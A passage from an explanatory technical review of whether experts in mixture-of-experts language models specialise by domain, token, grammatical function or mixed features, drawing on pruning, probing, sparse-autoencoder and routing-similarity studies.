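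He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, argue that abilities are spread across experts. They deleted half the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE using several established selection methods, and scores on mathematics and programming collapsed. Jha suggests that such failures come from choosing experts without regard to the domain the model is later tested on. That cannot be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues chose the experts using school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and scores on GSM8K also collapsed. Deleting the least important half of the neurons inside every expert worked much better.

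The number of experts needed also depends on the domain. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, needed to keep at least 32 routed experts per layer for mathematics and 64 for programming to avoid substantial losses.

### Subject matter or visible differences in the text

The evidence of specialisation is clearest for languages and program code, whose tokens also look unlike ordinary English. An expert could specialise in them by recognising their tokens rather than their subject. In OLMoE, the expert most strongly tied to particular tokens mainly processes non-alphabetic ones, including Cyrillic letters and the Devanagari letters used for Hindi. *OpenMoE* (2024), an early study of open models, reports fairly clear specialisation between natural languages but little between programming languages, even for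 rare ones such as Assembly.

The position of language experts in the model fits this explanation. They matter most in early layers, where the hidden state still depends mainly on the token itself, and in late layers, just before the model predicts the next token. In the middle layers, where languages share experts, a token's meaning probably matters more than its form.

For subjects, Bandarkar and colleagues found a different pattern. Routing for mathematics and medicine differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers. These differences were weaker than those between languages, but they are some of the better evidence that routing responds to subject matter, because they appeared where the surface form of the text should matter least. However, format could also explain the result, since the mathematics and medicine texts were instructions and questions, while the general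 text consisted of ordinary passages.

Comparing identical tokens avoids part of this problem. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used. The experts were largely the same in the first layer but diverged in later ones. The same happened with a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The router therefore responded to context as well as to the token, although two examples cannot show how general this is.

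Comparing prose from two fields should be a harder test of domain specialisation than comparing prose with code or a foreign language. *MoEXViz* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting experts, compares biomedical and legal prompts in the final layer of three models. Six of the top eight experts differed in OLMoE, one of two in JetMoE-8B and two of six in DeepSeekMoE-16B. The paper used only five prompts per field and did not compare two sets of legal prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the subject.

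Dong and colleagues' removal of science-only experts comes closest to a causal test of this kind, because science questions and competition mathematics both mix English with formulas. Removing those experts lowered the science score by 11.8 points and did not lower the mathematics score. But the science test was multiple choice and the mathematics problems required a numerical answer, so the experts may have specialised by answer format as well as by subject.

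## Experts that follow tokens, grammar or narrow tasks

Some researchers think that experts divide language mainly by form, with one expert handling punctuation and another handling verbs, for example. On this view, an expert is used more often for code or law because the kinds of token it handles are more common there.

### Punctuation, verbs and indentation

Google's ST-MoE models had an encoder, which read a passage with gaps in it, and a decoder, which wrote the missing pieces. For *ST-MoE* (2022), Barret Zoph's team read through the tokens that each expert received in a model with 32 experts per layer. In the encoder, they found experts that mostly received punctuation, articles, verbs, proper names or numbers. They caution that they selected these examples, and that many other experts had no clear specialism.

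Every encoder layer had at least one expert for the placeholder tokens that mark gaps in the input text. The team used entropy to measure how widely the router spread these tokens. Entropy would be 3.5 if all 32 experts received equal shares. In the encoder, it fell from 2.2 in the first expert layer to 1.2 in the last, equivalent to an even spread over about nine experts in the first and three in the last. In the decoder, it was 3.4 in every layer, and the team found no meaningful specialisation.

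Zoph's team suspected that load balancing had kept the decoder's experts from specialising. The decoder balanced its load over groups of about 456 tokens, against 2,048 in the encoder, and many of those tokens were placeholders. Load balancing could also explain why, surprisingly, the experts in a multilingual version did not specialise by language. One expert took both English "for" and French "pour". Each group held only two to four sequences, so balancing pushed the router to spread every language over all the experts, much as Qiu and colleagues later found with micro-batches. Zoph's team tried balancing globally, but this usually made both the balance and the model worse.

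Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for subject specialists by counting how often each of Mixtral 8x7B's eight experts ran on different parts of the Pile, in the first, a middle and the last layer. The distributions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed slightly. Form seemed to matter more than subject, as indentation in program code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

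Their counts for neighbouring tokens complicate this picture. In the first layer, two consecutive tokens had the same top expert about 14% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. In the middle layer the figure was 24% to 28%. Neighbouring tokens usually differ in grammatical role but share a context, so the middle layer may have been responding to context as well as form. (Uneven use of the experts would also raise the figure.)

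*OpenMoE* gives the strongest version of the token view. It found that a token such as "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", and called this context-independent specialisation. Similar tokens also went to the same expert. One expert's top tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". A third expert's top tokens were the equals sign, "and" and the line break, which are common in both code and mathematics, the two domains it had seemed to specialise in.

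These assignments barely changed during training, even after the team cut code from 52% to 20% of the training text and switched to a different training objective. The team suggests that an expert handles unfamiliar tokens badly, so sending a token to a different expert raises the loss and training reverses the change.

*OLMoE* measured the same effect in a model trained on about five times as much text. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of expert choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 40% of training, the match was up to about 80%. Much of the routing therefore settles early, but a fair share keeps changing.

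### Whether Mixtral is a special case

OpenMoE's team found the same token-bound routing in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mistral built Mixtral from its dense model, Mistral 7B, by copying each feed-forward block eight times. Jiang and colleagues describe the two models as having the same architecture except for the eight blocks, which is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't prove it. Copied experts would start out identical, so there would be little basis for routing a token to one over another. The hidden states would also already carry context when routing began, so the router could rely less on the token alone.

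This could explain why Mixtral's experts are less tied to tokens than those of other models, but not why they don't specialise by subject. OpenMoE was trained from scratch, and it also spread text from different sources almost evenly over its experts.

*RouterInterp* repeats the Mixtral analysis on a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, and finds a similar result. At an early, a middle and a late layer, routing preferences cluster tightly around 1, meaning no preference. If each source had dedicated experts, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. The maximum is 8 for an expert that handles an average share of tokens, because gpt-oss-20b runs an eighth of its experts on each token.

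The result is good evidence against experts reserved for one source, but weaker evidence against milder preferences. Some of the randomly chosen experts had strong peaks on GitHub or arXiv text, and an expert with a preference of 2 and an even load runs on a quarter of that source's tokens. The sources are also only a rough stand-in for subjects, as the study acknowledges.

By contrast, OLMoE gives evidence of specialisation by domain, since one expert in its first layer ran on nearly all arXiv tokens. But vocabulary explains some of the preferences. An expert in layer 7 that was active on both code and scientific papers handled measurement terms such as "sq" and "GHz". Another, among the three most active on books, handled family words such as "brother" and "daughter".

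*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found that routing whole sequences, rather than individual tokens, can produce weak specialisation by topic. The router chooses once for the whole sequence, so it can't send punctuation to different experts from the rest of the text.

### Why depth matters

Wang and colleagues tested the word "apple" and found that the experts chosen for its everyday and programming uses diverged after the first layer. They conclude that routing depends on context, and they attribute OpenMoE's opposite finding to too little training. OpenMoE's 8-billion-parameter model was weak, scoring 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

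The way a transformer builds its hidden states explains why the answer changes with depth. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Leaving aside normalisation, the state that reaches a router is the token's original encoding *e* plus the sum *u* of all earlier updates, so a router score splits into two parts:

$$z_i = r_i \cdot e + r_i \cdot u$$

The first part is the same wherever the token occurs. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the second part depends on context. Suppose the first part favours expert 1 over expert 2 by 2.0. In an early layer, context might change that gap by up to 0.3, so the token would go to expert 1 in every sentence. In a deeper layer with the same starting gap, context might change it by up to 2.5, which would send the token to expert 2 in some sentences.

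*RouterInterp* tests how well the token alone predicts routing. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, the researchers predicted whether the router would choose it, using only the current token, the current and previous tokens, or the 128 most active entries of the hidden state. The table gives the average F1 score for each method. Always predicting "yes" would score about 0.22 for an expert that receives an even share of the tokens.

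| Layer (of 24) | Current token | Current and previous token | Part of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.519 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.638 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.586 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.559 |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.630 |

In layer 4, two tokens predict the routing slightly better than part of the hidden state does. By layer 12, the current token predicts little, but the hidden state still predicts a good deal. This varies by model, and in layer 11 of OLMoE, which has only 16 layers, the current token alone scores 0.564.

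Near the output, the hidden state has to support the prediction of the next token. OLMoE's developers found that later layers route more by the token the model is about to predict than by the token it has just read. An expert in a late layer can therefore follow likely next tokens. For example, it might run on "in the" because "room" or "end" is likely to come next.

Layer depth does not fully explain the disagreement, because OpenMoE reports no significant differences between layers. Its model may therefore have lacked context-dependent routing. Undertraining is a plausible cause, but the paper also reports token-bound routing in DeepSeekMoE.

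### Neurons that respond to one concept

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks, rather than specialising by subject or simply sorting tokens. They start with neurons, which in dense models are often polysemantic (each responds to several unrelated concepts), probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. An expert receives only part of the text, so its neurons may have fewer concepts to represent.

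To test this, they used a method called sparse probing to compare six dense models with six mixture-of-experts models on 58 concepts. The concepts were parts of speech, features of LaTeX and program code, and simple properties such as capital letters.

1. *Collect tokens.* They gathered 5,000 tokens per concept, half of which fitted it. For an expert, they kept only the tokens that the router sent to it.
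2. *Choose neurons.* They picked the *k* neurons whose average activity differed most between fitting and other tokens, with *k* from 1 to 64.
3. *Train a classifier.* A simple classifier learned to recognise the concept from those neurons alone, and they tested it on a quarter of the tokens that they had held out.
4. *Keep the best.* They repeated this for every layer and every expert, and reported the best score for each concept.

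If a classifier can detect a concept from one neuron, the model has a neuron that tracks that concept. Classifiers for the mixture-of-experts models often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while those for dense models usually needed more. OLMoE scored higher than the dense OLMo 7B, which has about as many parameters in total and seven times as many active ones. Models with sparser routing also tended to score higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored higher than its dense counterparts but lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

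The last step picks the best of many candidates, which gives an unfair advantage to models with sparser routing because they tend to have more candidates.

| Model | Share of experts run per token | Layers or experts to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (dense) | – | 32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1/4 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1/8 | 768 |
| OLMoE | 1/8 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1/16 | 6,144 |

A rough calculation suggests how much luck could contribute. Suppose every layer and every expert has a true accuracy of 80% at recognising a concept. A dense layer is tested on 1,250 tokens, so its measured accuracy is typically off by about one point, and the best of 32 layers would score about 82%. An OLMoE expert that receives an eighth of the tokens is tested on only about 156, so its measured accuracy is typically off by three points, and the best of 1,024 such experts would score near 90%. This assumes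 that the errors are independent and that the same held-out tokens are used both to pick the winner and to score it.

Filtering the tokens could also inflate the scores. Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens that fit a concept with those that didn't, and only then removed the ones the router had sent to other experts. If 95% of an expert's remaining tokens fit the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron, so the high score would come from the router's selection of tokens.

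Herbst and colleagues chose the best layer in dense models as well as mixture-of-experts models, so that a poor choice of layer could not distort the comparison. This fairly tests whether a model has a clean detector for a concept anywhere, but it is weaker evidence about typical neurons. A neuron that detects digits well may also respond to French verbs, which a test of one concept at a time would miss. A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, and would divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as there are experts. Experiments on toy models, which Herbst and colleagues cite, also found less sharing of neurons with sparser routing, so the trend may well be real, though its size is uncertain.

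### From neurons to labelled tasks

A short description might capture what a whole expert does if the expert has fairly clean neurons and receives a restricted set of tokens. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, about 1,100 experts in all. Most labels scored above 0.8 in their test, and the Qwen3 labels often scored above 0.9.

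The labels did much worse when *RouterInterp* regenerated them with the same method and applied a stricter test. Average scores were 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where accepting every passage would give 0.26. On OLMoE, a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens did better, at 0.342, and 19% of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

The stricter test also covers passages where an expert contributed little, and a label can be right about an expert's strongest contributions but miss most of what it does. In one failure that Herbst and colleagues describe, 11 of the 20 passages for an OLMoE expert contained "i.e.", so the expert was labelled as completing abbreviations, but it also completed file paths and ordinary words such as "Answers".

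Herbst and colleagues also used the sentences they had written from the labels, 20 for each expert, to check whether experts push the model towards the words their labels imply. Each expert's output is added to the hidden state, so one can estimate how much the expert raised the score of a particular next word, a method called direct logit attribution. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", they could estimate how much the expert contributed to "room" when the model had read as far as "in the".

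In most cases, the expert was either the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. Ranking first is informative, but ranking in the top eight is much less so. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the expert ran. The test estimates contributions without changing the model, so it also does not show that the expert is necessary to produce the word.

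Herbst and colleagues sort the labels into four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Word parts | OLMoE, layer 1 | continues chemical terms after pieces such as "amine" |
| Syntax | ERNIE, layer 15 | predicts what follows "and", "or" and "for" |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE, layer 4 | continues patents and legal documents |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15 | closes brackets in LaTeX |

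They describe a loose progression from early to late layers, with experts handling word parts first, then syntax, then subject knowledge, and finally formatting. Their patent expert is in layer 4 of 16, which is earlier than this order suggests. Some experts are extremely narrow, such as one in Qwen3 that responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

A smaller study, *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), found less strict specialisation. The router favoured experts 1 and 3 for sentences testing grammar, and experts 3 to 5 for those testing syntax, but no expert was exclusive to one category.

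Herbst and colleagues make the main quantitative argument for narrow tasks, using their divergence score over vocabulary clusters. In OLMoE's late layers, the words that experts promote look far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues reason that a subject specialist would already stand out with ten broad clusters, so the late experts must specialise more narrowly.

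Part of this gap is built into the measure, because splitting clusters into smaller ones never lowers the score. But a large rise does mean that an expert is narrower than the broad clusters. For example, an expert that promotes only words from one of ten equal clusters scores 0.76. If it promotes all those words evenly, its score stays at 0.76 however finely the clusters are split. If it promotes only a tenth of them, its score rises to 0.96 once the clusters are fine enough.

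The broad clusters do not all correspond to subjects, which weakens the evidence against subject experts. The example that Herbst and colleagues give from the set of ten is a cluster of word stems, such as "analys", "synth" and "correl". An expert that specialised in biology could score low with ten clusters because its words were scattered over several clusters of this kind. The scores support the claim that late experts in OLMoE promote narrow sets of words, but they do not rule out experts for whole subjects, and the patent expert looks like one.

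## Experts that serve many unrelated features

Herbst and colleagues describe each expert by one narrow task. In *RouterInterp*, Ilya Lasy, Nora Yinuo Cai and Kola Ayonrinde propose that a typical expert has many unrelated specialisms. One expert they picked at random from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b handles words for injuries such as "bruised", program code, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another handles both C preprocessor directives (instructions in program code) and the names of herbs and spices.

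### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The account extends an idea about neurons. Interpretability researchers often assume that a model represents a concept, which they call a feature, as a direction in the hidden state:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f s_f\,d_f$$

Here *d<sub>f</sub>* is the direction of feature *f*, *s<sub>f</sub>* is how strongly the feature is present in this token, and *b* is a constant. A model with no more features than dimensions could place all the directions at right angles and read each feature separately. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others, which is called interference.

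For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a cutoff at zero removes the two false readings. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. If each feature appears on a tenth of tokens, independently of the others, two or more occur together on 2.8% of tokens. The drawback of superposition is that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

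A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to undo this mixing. It computes strengths for many candidate features from a hidden state, keeps the few strongest, and rebuilds the hidden state as the weighted sum above. Training adjusts the directions to make the rebuilt state match the original. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so a person or a language model names each feature afterwards by reading the passages where it is strongest. Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features for OLMoE, 16 times the width of its hidden state, and kept 32 features per token. For gpt-oss-20b they used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active at a time.

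This suits the study of routing because a gate's scores are linear. Substituting the sum into the score of expert *i* gives

$$z_i \approx r_i \cdot b + \sum_f s_f\,(r_i \cdot d_f)$$

so each feature raises or lowers each expert's score by an amount proportional to its strength. The formula is approximate. The rebuilt state misses part of the original, from under 1% of the variance in OLMoE's layer 3 to 22% in layer 15. The autoencoders also read the hidden state before the layer's attention step, and the router reads it afterwards.

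### More micro-domains than experts

Lasy and colleagues use autoencoder features as stand-ins for micro-domains. In gpt-oss-20b, each layer has 32 experts and the autoencoder has 4,096 features for each expert, so some experts must handle many micro-domains. If experts specialise by domain, the micro-domains that share an expert should be related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed account, they should be mostly unrelated.

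Features do outnumber experts, although the ratio depends on how many features the autoencoder's trainers chose. Even the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam outnumber gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts. Kimi K3's 896 experts are enough to assign one to each subject, but not to each of thousands of finer categories.

However, counting features does not favour either account, since an expert with 4,096 medical features would also fit the count. Counting also considers experts one at a time, whereas gpt-oss-20b runs four per token. That allows 35,960 combinations, so a micro-domain could have a combination almost to itself while sharing each of its experts with other micro-domains. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations may be easier to interpret than single experts.

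### Interference inside an expert

Their first argument for unrelated mixtures is that they cause less interference. An expert serves far more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Features for diodes and bruises can safely do so, because hardly any token involves both. Features that often occur together would interfere with each other, so training pushes the router to send them to different experts.

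In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied interference in toy models that compress a list of numbers, each standing for a feature, and then rebuild it. They compared a dense model that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions with mixtures that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model packed the most features into each dimension, and mixtures with more experts packed fewer. In a smaller mixture that ran one expert per input, features in different experts did not interfere. However, the dense model rebuilt the lists more accurately at every level of sparsity.

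These results support the premise that a feature competes mainly with others in the same expert. They cannot show that routers tend to group unrelated features, because the toy features were all independent of one another. When Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with five random features, each expert came to cleanly represent only the most important of its five. Some mixtures of unrelated features in real models may likewise arise by chance from the starting weights.

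The argument is also weaker than it looks because experts process one token at a time. Drug names and disease names often appear in the same article but seldom on the same token, so they could share neurons with almost as little interference as diodes and bruises. They may also need similar processing, which would be a reason to put them in the same expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens by similar content or by the processing they need. The 2021 experiments with hash layers do give the interference argument some indirect support, since grouping similar tokens in one expert did worse than grouping tokens at random.

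An expert that serves unrelated features can still have the easily interpreted neurons that Chaudhari and colleagues, and Herbst and colleagues, found inside experts. For example, it can have one neuron for bruises and another for diodes, even though no single subject describes the tokens it receives.

### Balancing that scatters a domain

The second argument is that load balancing can spread each domain across all the experts. Suppose a layer has four experts and each processor balances the load over one document at a time. If a medical document contains drug names, symptoms, anatomy and procedures in equal parts, the router can balance the load by sending one part to each expert. If it does the same with a legal document and a piece of code, every expert ends up with one part of each domain.

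The experiments of Qiu and colleagues, described in the section on load balancing, give good support to the premise that narrow balancing scatters a domain's tokens. But scattering does not have to give each expert a mixture of unrelated features. The router could also balance every document by sending nouns to one expert, verbs to another, punctuation to a third and everything else to a fourth, so that each expert had a coherent job unrelated to subject. Qiu and colleagues suggest that narrow balancing partly explains why earlier studies saw routing by token and not by domain, which fits this division of tokens by type better than it fits unrelated mixtures.

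It is also unclear how far the premise applies to the two models Lasy and colleagues studied. They note that OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens and that OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss. The size of the whole batch matters less than how much text enters each balancing calculation. A direct test would compare the experts of two models that differ only in that amount, but Lasy and colleagues compared finished models.

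### How many topics one expert covers

The study's main evidence is a count of the topics among the features that send tokens to each expert. The study measured how close an expert is to selection by its routing margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat. The toy layer from the section on gated routing runs two experts, and its scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Expert 3 scores 0.1 and has to beat 1.0, so its margin is −0.9.

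1. *Rank the features.* They estimated how much each feature adds to an expert's margin, and favoured features that add more when the expert runs than when it does not.
2. *Assign them.* Each feature went to at most one expert, the one for which it ranked highest, and each expert kept its top 20.
3. *Group them by meaning.* A language model described each feature in words. K-means then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters.
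4. *Count.* The result for an expert is the number of different clusters among its 20 features.

The 20 features of an expert devoted to one domain should all fall in one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equal clusters would cover about 16.6. On average, an expert's features covered 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, about as many as 20 random features would cover if they came from only 14 or 15 equal clusters. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than chance, but far from covering a single topic.

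The comparison with chance depends on the clusters being equal in size, which k-means does not ensure. If four fifths of the features fell into ten large clusters, the value expected by chance would be about 11.9, close to the measured values. Shuffling the real features among experts would give a fairer baseline.

The count also depends on the number of clusters. Chance alone gives 8.8 with 10 clusters and 19.1 with 200, so a raw count means little without its baseline. Lasy and colleagues chose about 50 clusters using a standard measure of how well clusters separate, but this does not ensure that each cluster is the size of a domain. An expert that specialises in medicine might cover separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and symptoms, and so score 3 or more. Predicting a count of exactly 1 is therefore too strict a test of domain specialisation, though a count near 11 would be hard to explain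 as one subject split into parts.

Giving each feature to at most one expert may also raise the count. The model runs several experts on each token, so their specialisms can overlap. If three experts all specialise in medical text, the medical features go to the expert where they rank highest, and the other two experts' lists fill with weaker features on other topics. The rule could also lower the count by removing general features, such as those for punctuation, from most lists. Lasy and colleagues report no results without the rule or with a different number of clusters, so the size of either effect is unknown.

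Features with different topics may also share a function. In the randomly chosen expert, the injury words include fragments such as "bruis" and "abras", and one electronics example is "rect" at the start of "rectifiers". Part of this expert's apparently scattered work may be completing split words, a narrow task of the kind Herbst and colleagues describe.

### Predicting and describing an expert's tokens

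Lasy and colleagues also tested whether the features can predict routing. They trained one simple classifier per expert on the features of about a million tokens. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.30 when predicting from the current token alone. The table shows how the score changed when the classifier used only the strongest features on each token.

| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | Strongest feature | Strongest 32 | All 128 |
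|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.490 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.260 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.185 | 0.632 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 0.089 | 0.414 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.280 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The features predicted routing better than the same number of hidden-state entries in every layer except 16, where the autoencoder also reconstructed the hidden state least accurately. Predictions improved when more features were used, which Lasy and colleagues interpret as a sign that experts are polysemantic. The improvement shows that routing depends on many features at once, but those features could all belong to one domain, as when a medical expert responds to dozens of medical features. High prediction scores are therefore compatible with both polysemantic experts and domain specialists.

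Written descriptions of the experts are a better test, because if an expert serves many unrelated features, a description that lists several unrelated contexts should beat one that looks for a single theme. To write each description, a language model read passages grouped by the expert's 45 most important features. Each group included passages that contained the feature, some where the expert ran and some where it did not. With a second model judging new passages, the descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for a list of frequent tokens, and 0.60 against 0.34 on OLMoE. In a check on 150 examples, the judging model agreed with human raters at least as often as the raters agreed with each other.

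Part of the gain over the token list comes from having a language model write the description. The table compares three kinds of evidence that the writing model received for gpt-oss-20b.

| Evidence for the description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent tokens and token pairs | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.417 |
| Whole passages the expert processed | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.417 |
| Passages grouped by feature | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.495 |

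Descriptions from whole passages were too broad and accepted many wrong passages, while descriptions from token pairs were too narrow. Grouping by feature improved on both, as the superposed account predicts. The improvement is 0.08, and the comparison with the token list overstates it as 0.19. Even with the best descriptions, about half of the accepted passages are wrong.

These results, together with the near-even routing across parts of the Pile, are fair evidence that many experts in the two models serve more than one subject. They are weaker evidence that those subjects are unrelated, or that the interference and balancing arguments explain why one expert serves several.

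### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

An expert that serves several domains may still favour one of them. Zhou and colleagues looked for such preferences in the neurons of six models. They used nine groups of text: code, plus free text and multiple-choice questions for each of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. For each group, they calculated every neuron's total contribution from its activity, its output weights and its expert's routing weight, then kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

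Sets from two samples of the same group overlapped by 58% to 74%, and sets from different groups by 15% to 24%. The gap persisted in comparisons within free text and within multiple choice, so format alone does not explain it.

The choice of tokens explains only part of the gap between overlap within groups and overlap between groups. When the analysis covered only token types that occur in every group, overlap between groups rose, from 24% to 48% in OLMoE. Common tokens therefore account for some of the sharing, which fits the view that experts follow tokens. But overlap within groups also rose, and 74% to 91% of the gap remained. The same token uses partly different neurons in medical text and in code.

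Zhou and colleagues then asked whether each domain has its own experts. They kept the neurons that made the list for exactly one group, which they call exclusive, and calculated an expert's enrichment for domain *d*:

$$F = \frac{\text{share of the expert's exclusive neurons that belong to } d}{\text{share of the layer's exclusive neurons that belong to } d}$$

If 10% of a layer's exclusive neurons are for code, an expert with 20 exclusive neurons, six of them for code, has an enrichment of 0.3/0.1 = 3 for code, even though its other 14 are for other domains. An expert counted as enriched if its enrichment was above 1 by more than chance would explain. The table shows percentages averaged over domains and layers.

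| Model | Enriched experts, share of all experts | Their share of the domain's exclusive neurons | Their share of routing, own domain | Their share of routing, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2 | 83.1 | 40.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6 | 83.0 | 30.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4 | 83.4 | 32.1 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1 | 83.3 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3 | 66.4 | 26.5 | 22.9 |
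| OLMoE | 17.5 | 72.4 | 30.1 | 16.6 |

A domain's exclusive neurons are thus concentrated in 13% to 23% of the experts, and the router sends that domain's tokens to those experts more often. These experts still handle a mix of domains. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the enriched experts take 40% of their own domain's routing and 14% of each other domain's. If all nine groups contributed equally, only about 26% of the work those experts received would come from their own domain. That is 2.4 times the even share, but about three quarters of the work would still come from elsewhere, so studies measuring preference and studies measuring purity could reach different conclusions about the same experts.

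Medical free text and medical questions count as separate groups, so a neuron that matters for both is not counted as exclusive to either. In five of the six models, these two groups had the largest overlap of any pair, between 41% and 52%. The exclusive neurons may therefore reflect a particular format or data source as much as a subject.

The neuron sets also show that mixed experts do more than apply one operation to every domain, because domains that share an expert use partly different neurons in it. If domains differed only in which experts they used, each expert's most important neurons would be the same for every domain, and two groups' sets would overlap by 29% to 49%, given how many neurons each expert contributes. The measured overlap was 15% to 24%. This fits the idea that one expert can have several separate functions, but the nine groups are too broad to show whether those functions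 are as unrelated as bruises and diodes.

The way work is divided among neurons also keeps changing after its division among experts has mostly settled. Between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMoE's pretraining, the typical rank correlation was 0.990 for expert importance and 0.939 for neuron importance. The neuron changes accumulated, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.337. In many cases neurons changed substantially while at most 5% of the routing changed, so an expert that receives nearly the same tokens can still change how it processes them.

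It is less clear whether neurons are a better unit than experts in practice. Zhou and colleagues removed the least important quarter of neurons across all domains and kept 91% to 98% of the original scores. In GLM-4.7-Flash, a version of this method that gave each domain equal weight averaged 71.9 on 11 tests, compared with 69.0 for removing a quarter of the experts. But when they removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, deleting whole experts scored 60.8, while their two neuron-based methods scored 52.7 and 40.2.

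## Whether routing patterns show specialisation at all

An expert can handle several domains and still favour one, which is a weak form of specialisation. Two papers from 2026 question whether routing patterns show even this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing only reflects similarities already present in the hidden states. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that a small group of experts does most of a layer's processing, whatever the subject.

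### Similar hidden states get similar scores

A router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick express this as a bound. Let *R* be the router matrix and let *x* and *x′* be the hidden states of two tokens. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the main directions of the hidden states in a sample of text. Then

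$$\lVert Rx - Rx' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\,\Pi \rVert\,\lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert \;+\; \lVert R(I-\Pi)(x-x') \rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by ‖*R*Π‖, the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a distance. The last term covers all the other directions, and keeping 1,200 of the 2,048 directions made it negligible in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The actual differences in scores were far below the bound, so it limits how far apart two tokens' scores can be but does not closely predict the distance between them.

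They compared the hidden states and scores of every pair of tokens in 16 web passages, using the middle layer of five models. Pairs with close hidden states had close scores in all five models, but pairs with distant hidden states had either close or distant scores.

Among 100 general web pages and 100 pages of mathematics, whole passages with similar average hidden states also used similar experts. Pairs made up of a web page and a mathematics page had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, which offers a simple explanation of why different domains use different experts.

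### Neither necessary nor quite sufficient

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that similarity of hidden states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. Their own measurements show that it isn't necessary, because tokens with very different hidden states can get similar router scores. This is unavoidable when the router has fewer rows than the hidden state has numbers. Kimi K3's router has 896 rows and its hidden state has 7,168 numbers, so a hidden state can change along at least 6,272 independent directions without changing any score.

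Similar hidden states produce similar scores, but top-k can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different choice of experts. For example, two tokens in the toy layer from the section on gated routing might have the hidden states (2, 0.41) and (2, 0.39).

| Hidden state | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.41) | 2 | 0.410 | 0.395 | −1.59 | 1 and 2 |
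| (2, 0.39) | 2 | 0.390 | 0.405 | −1.61 | 1 and 3 |

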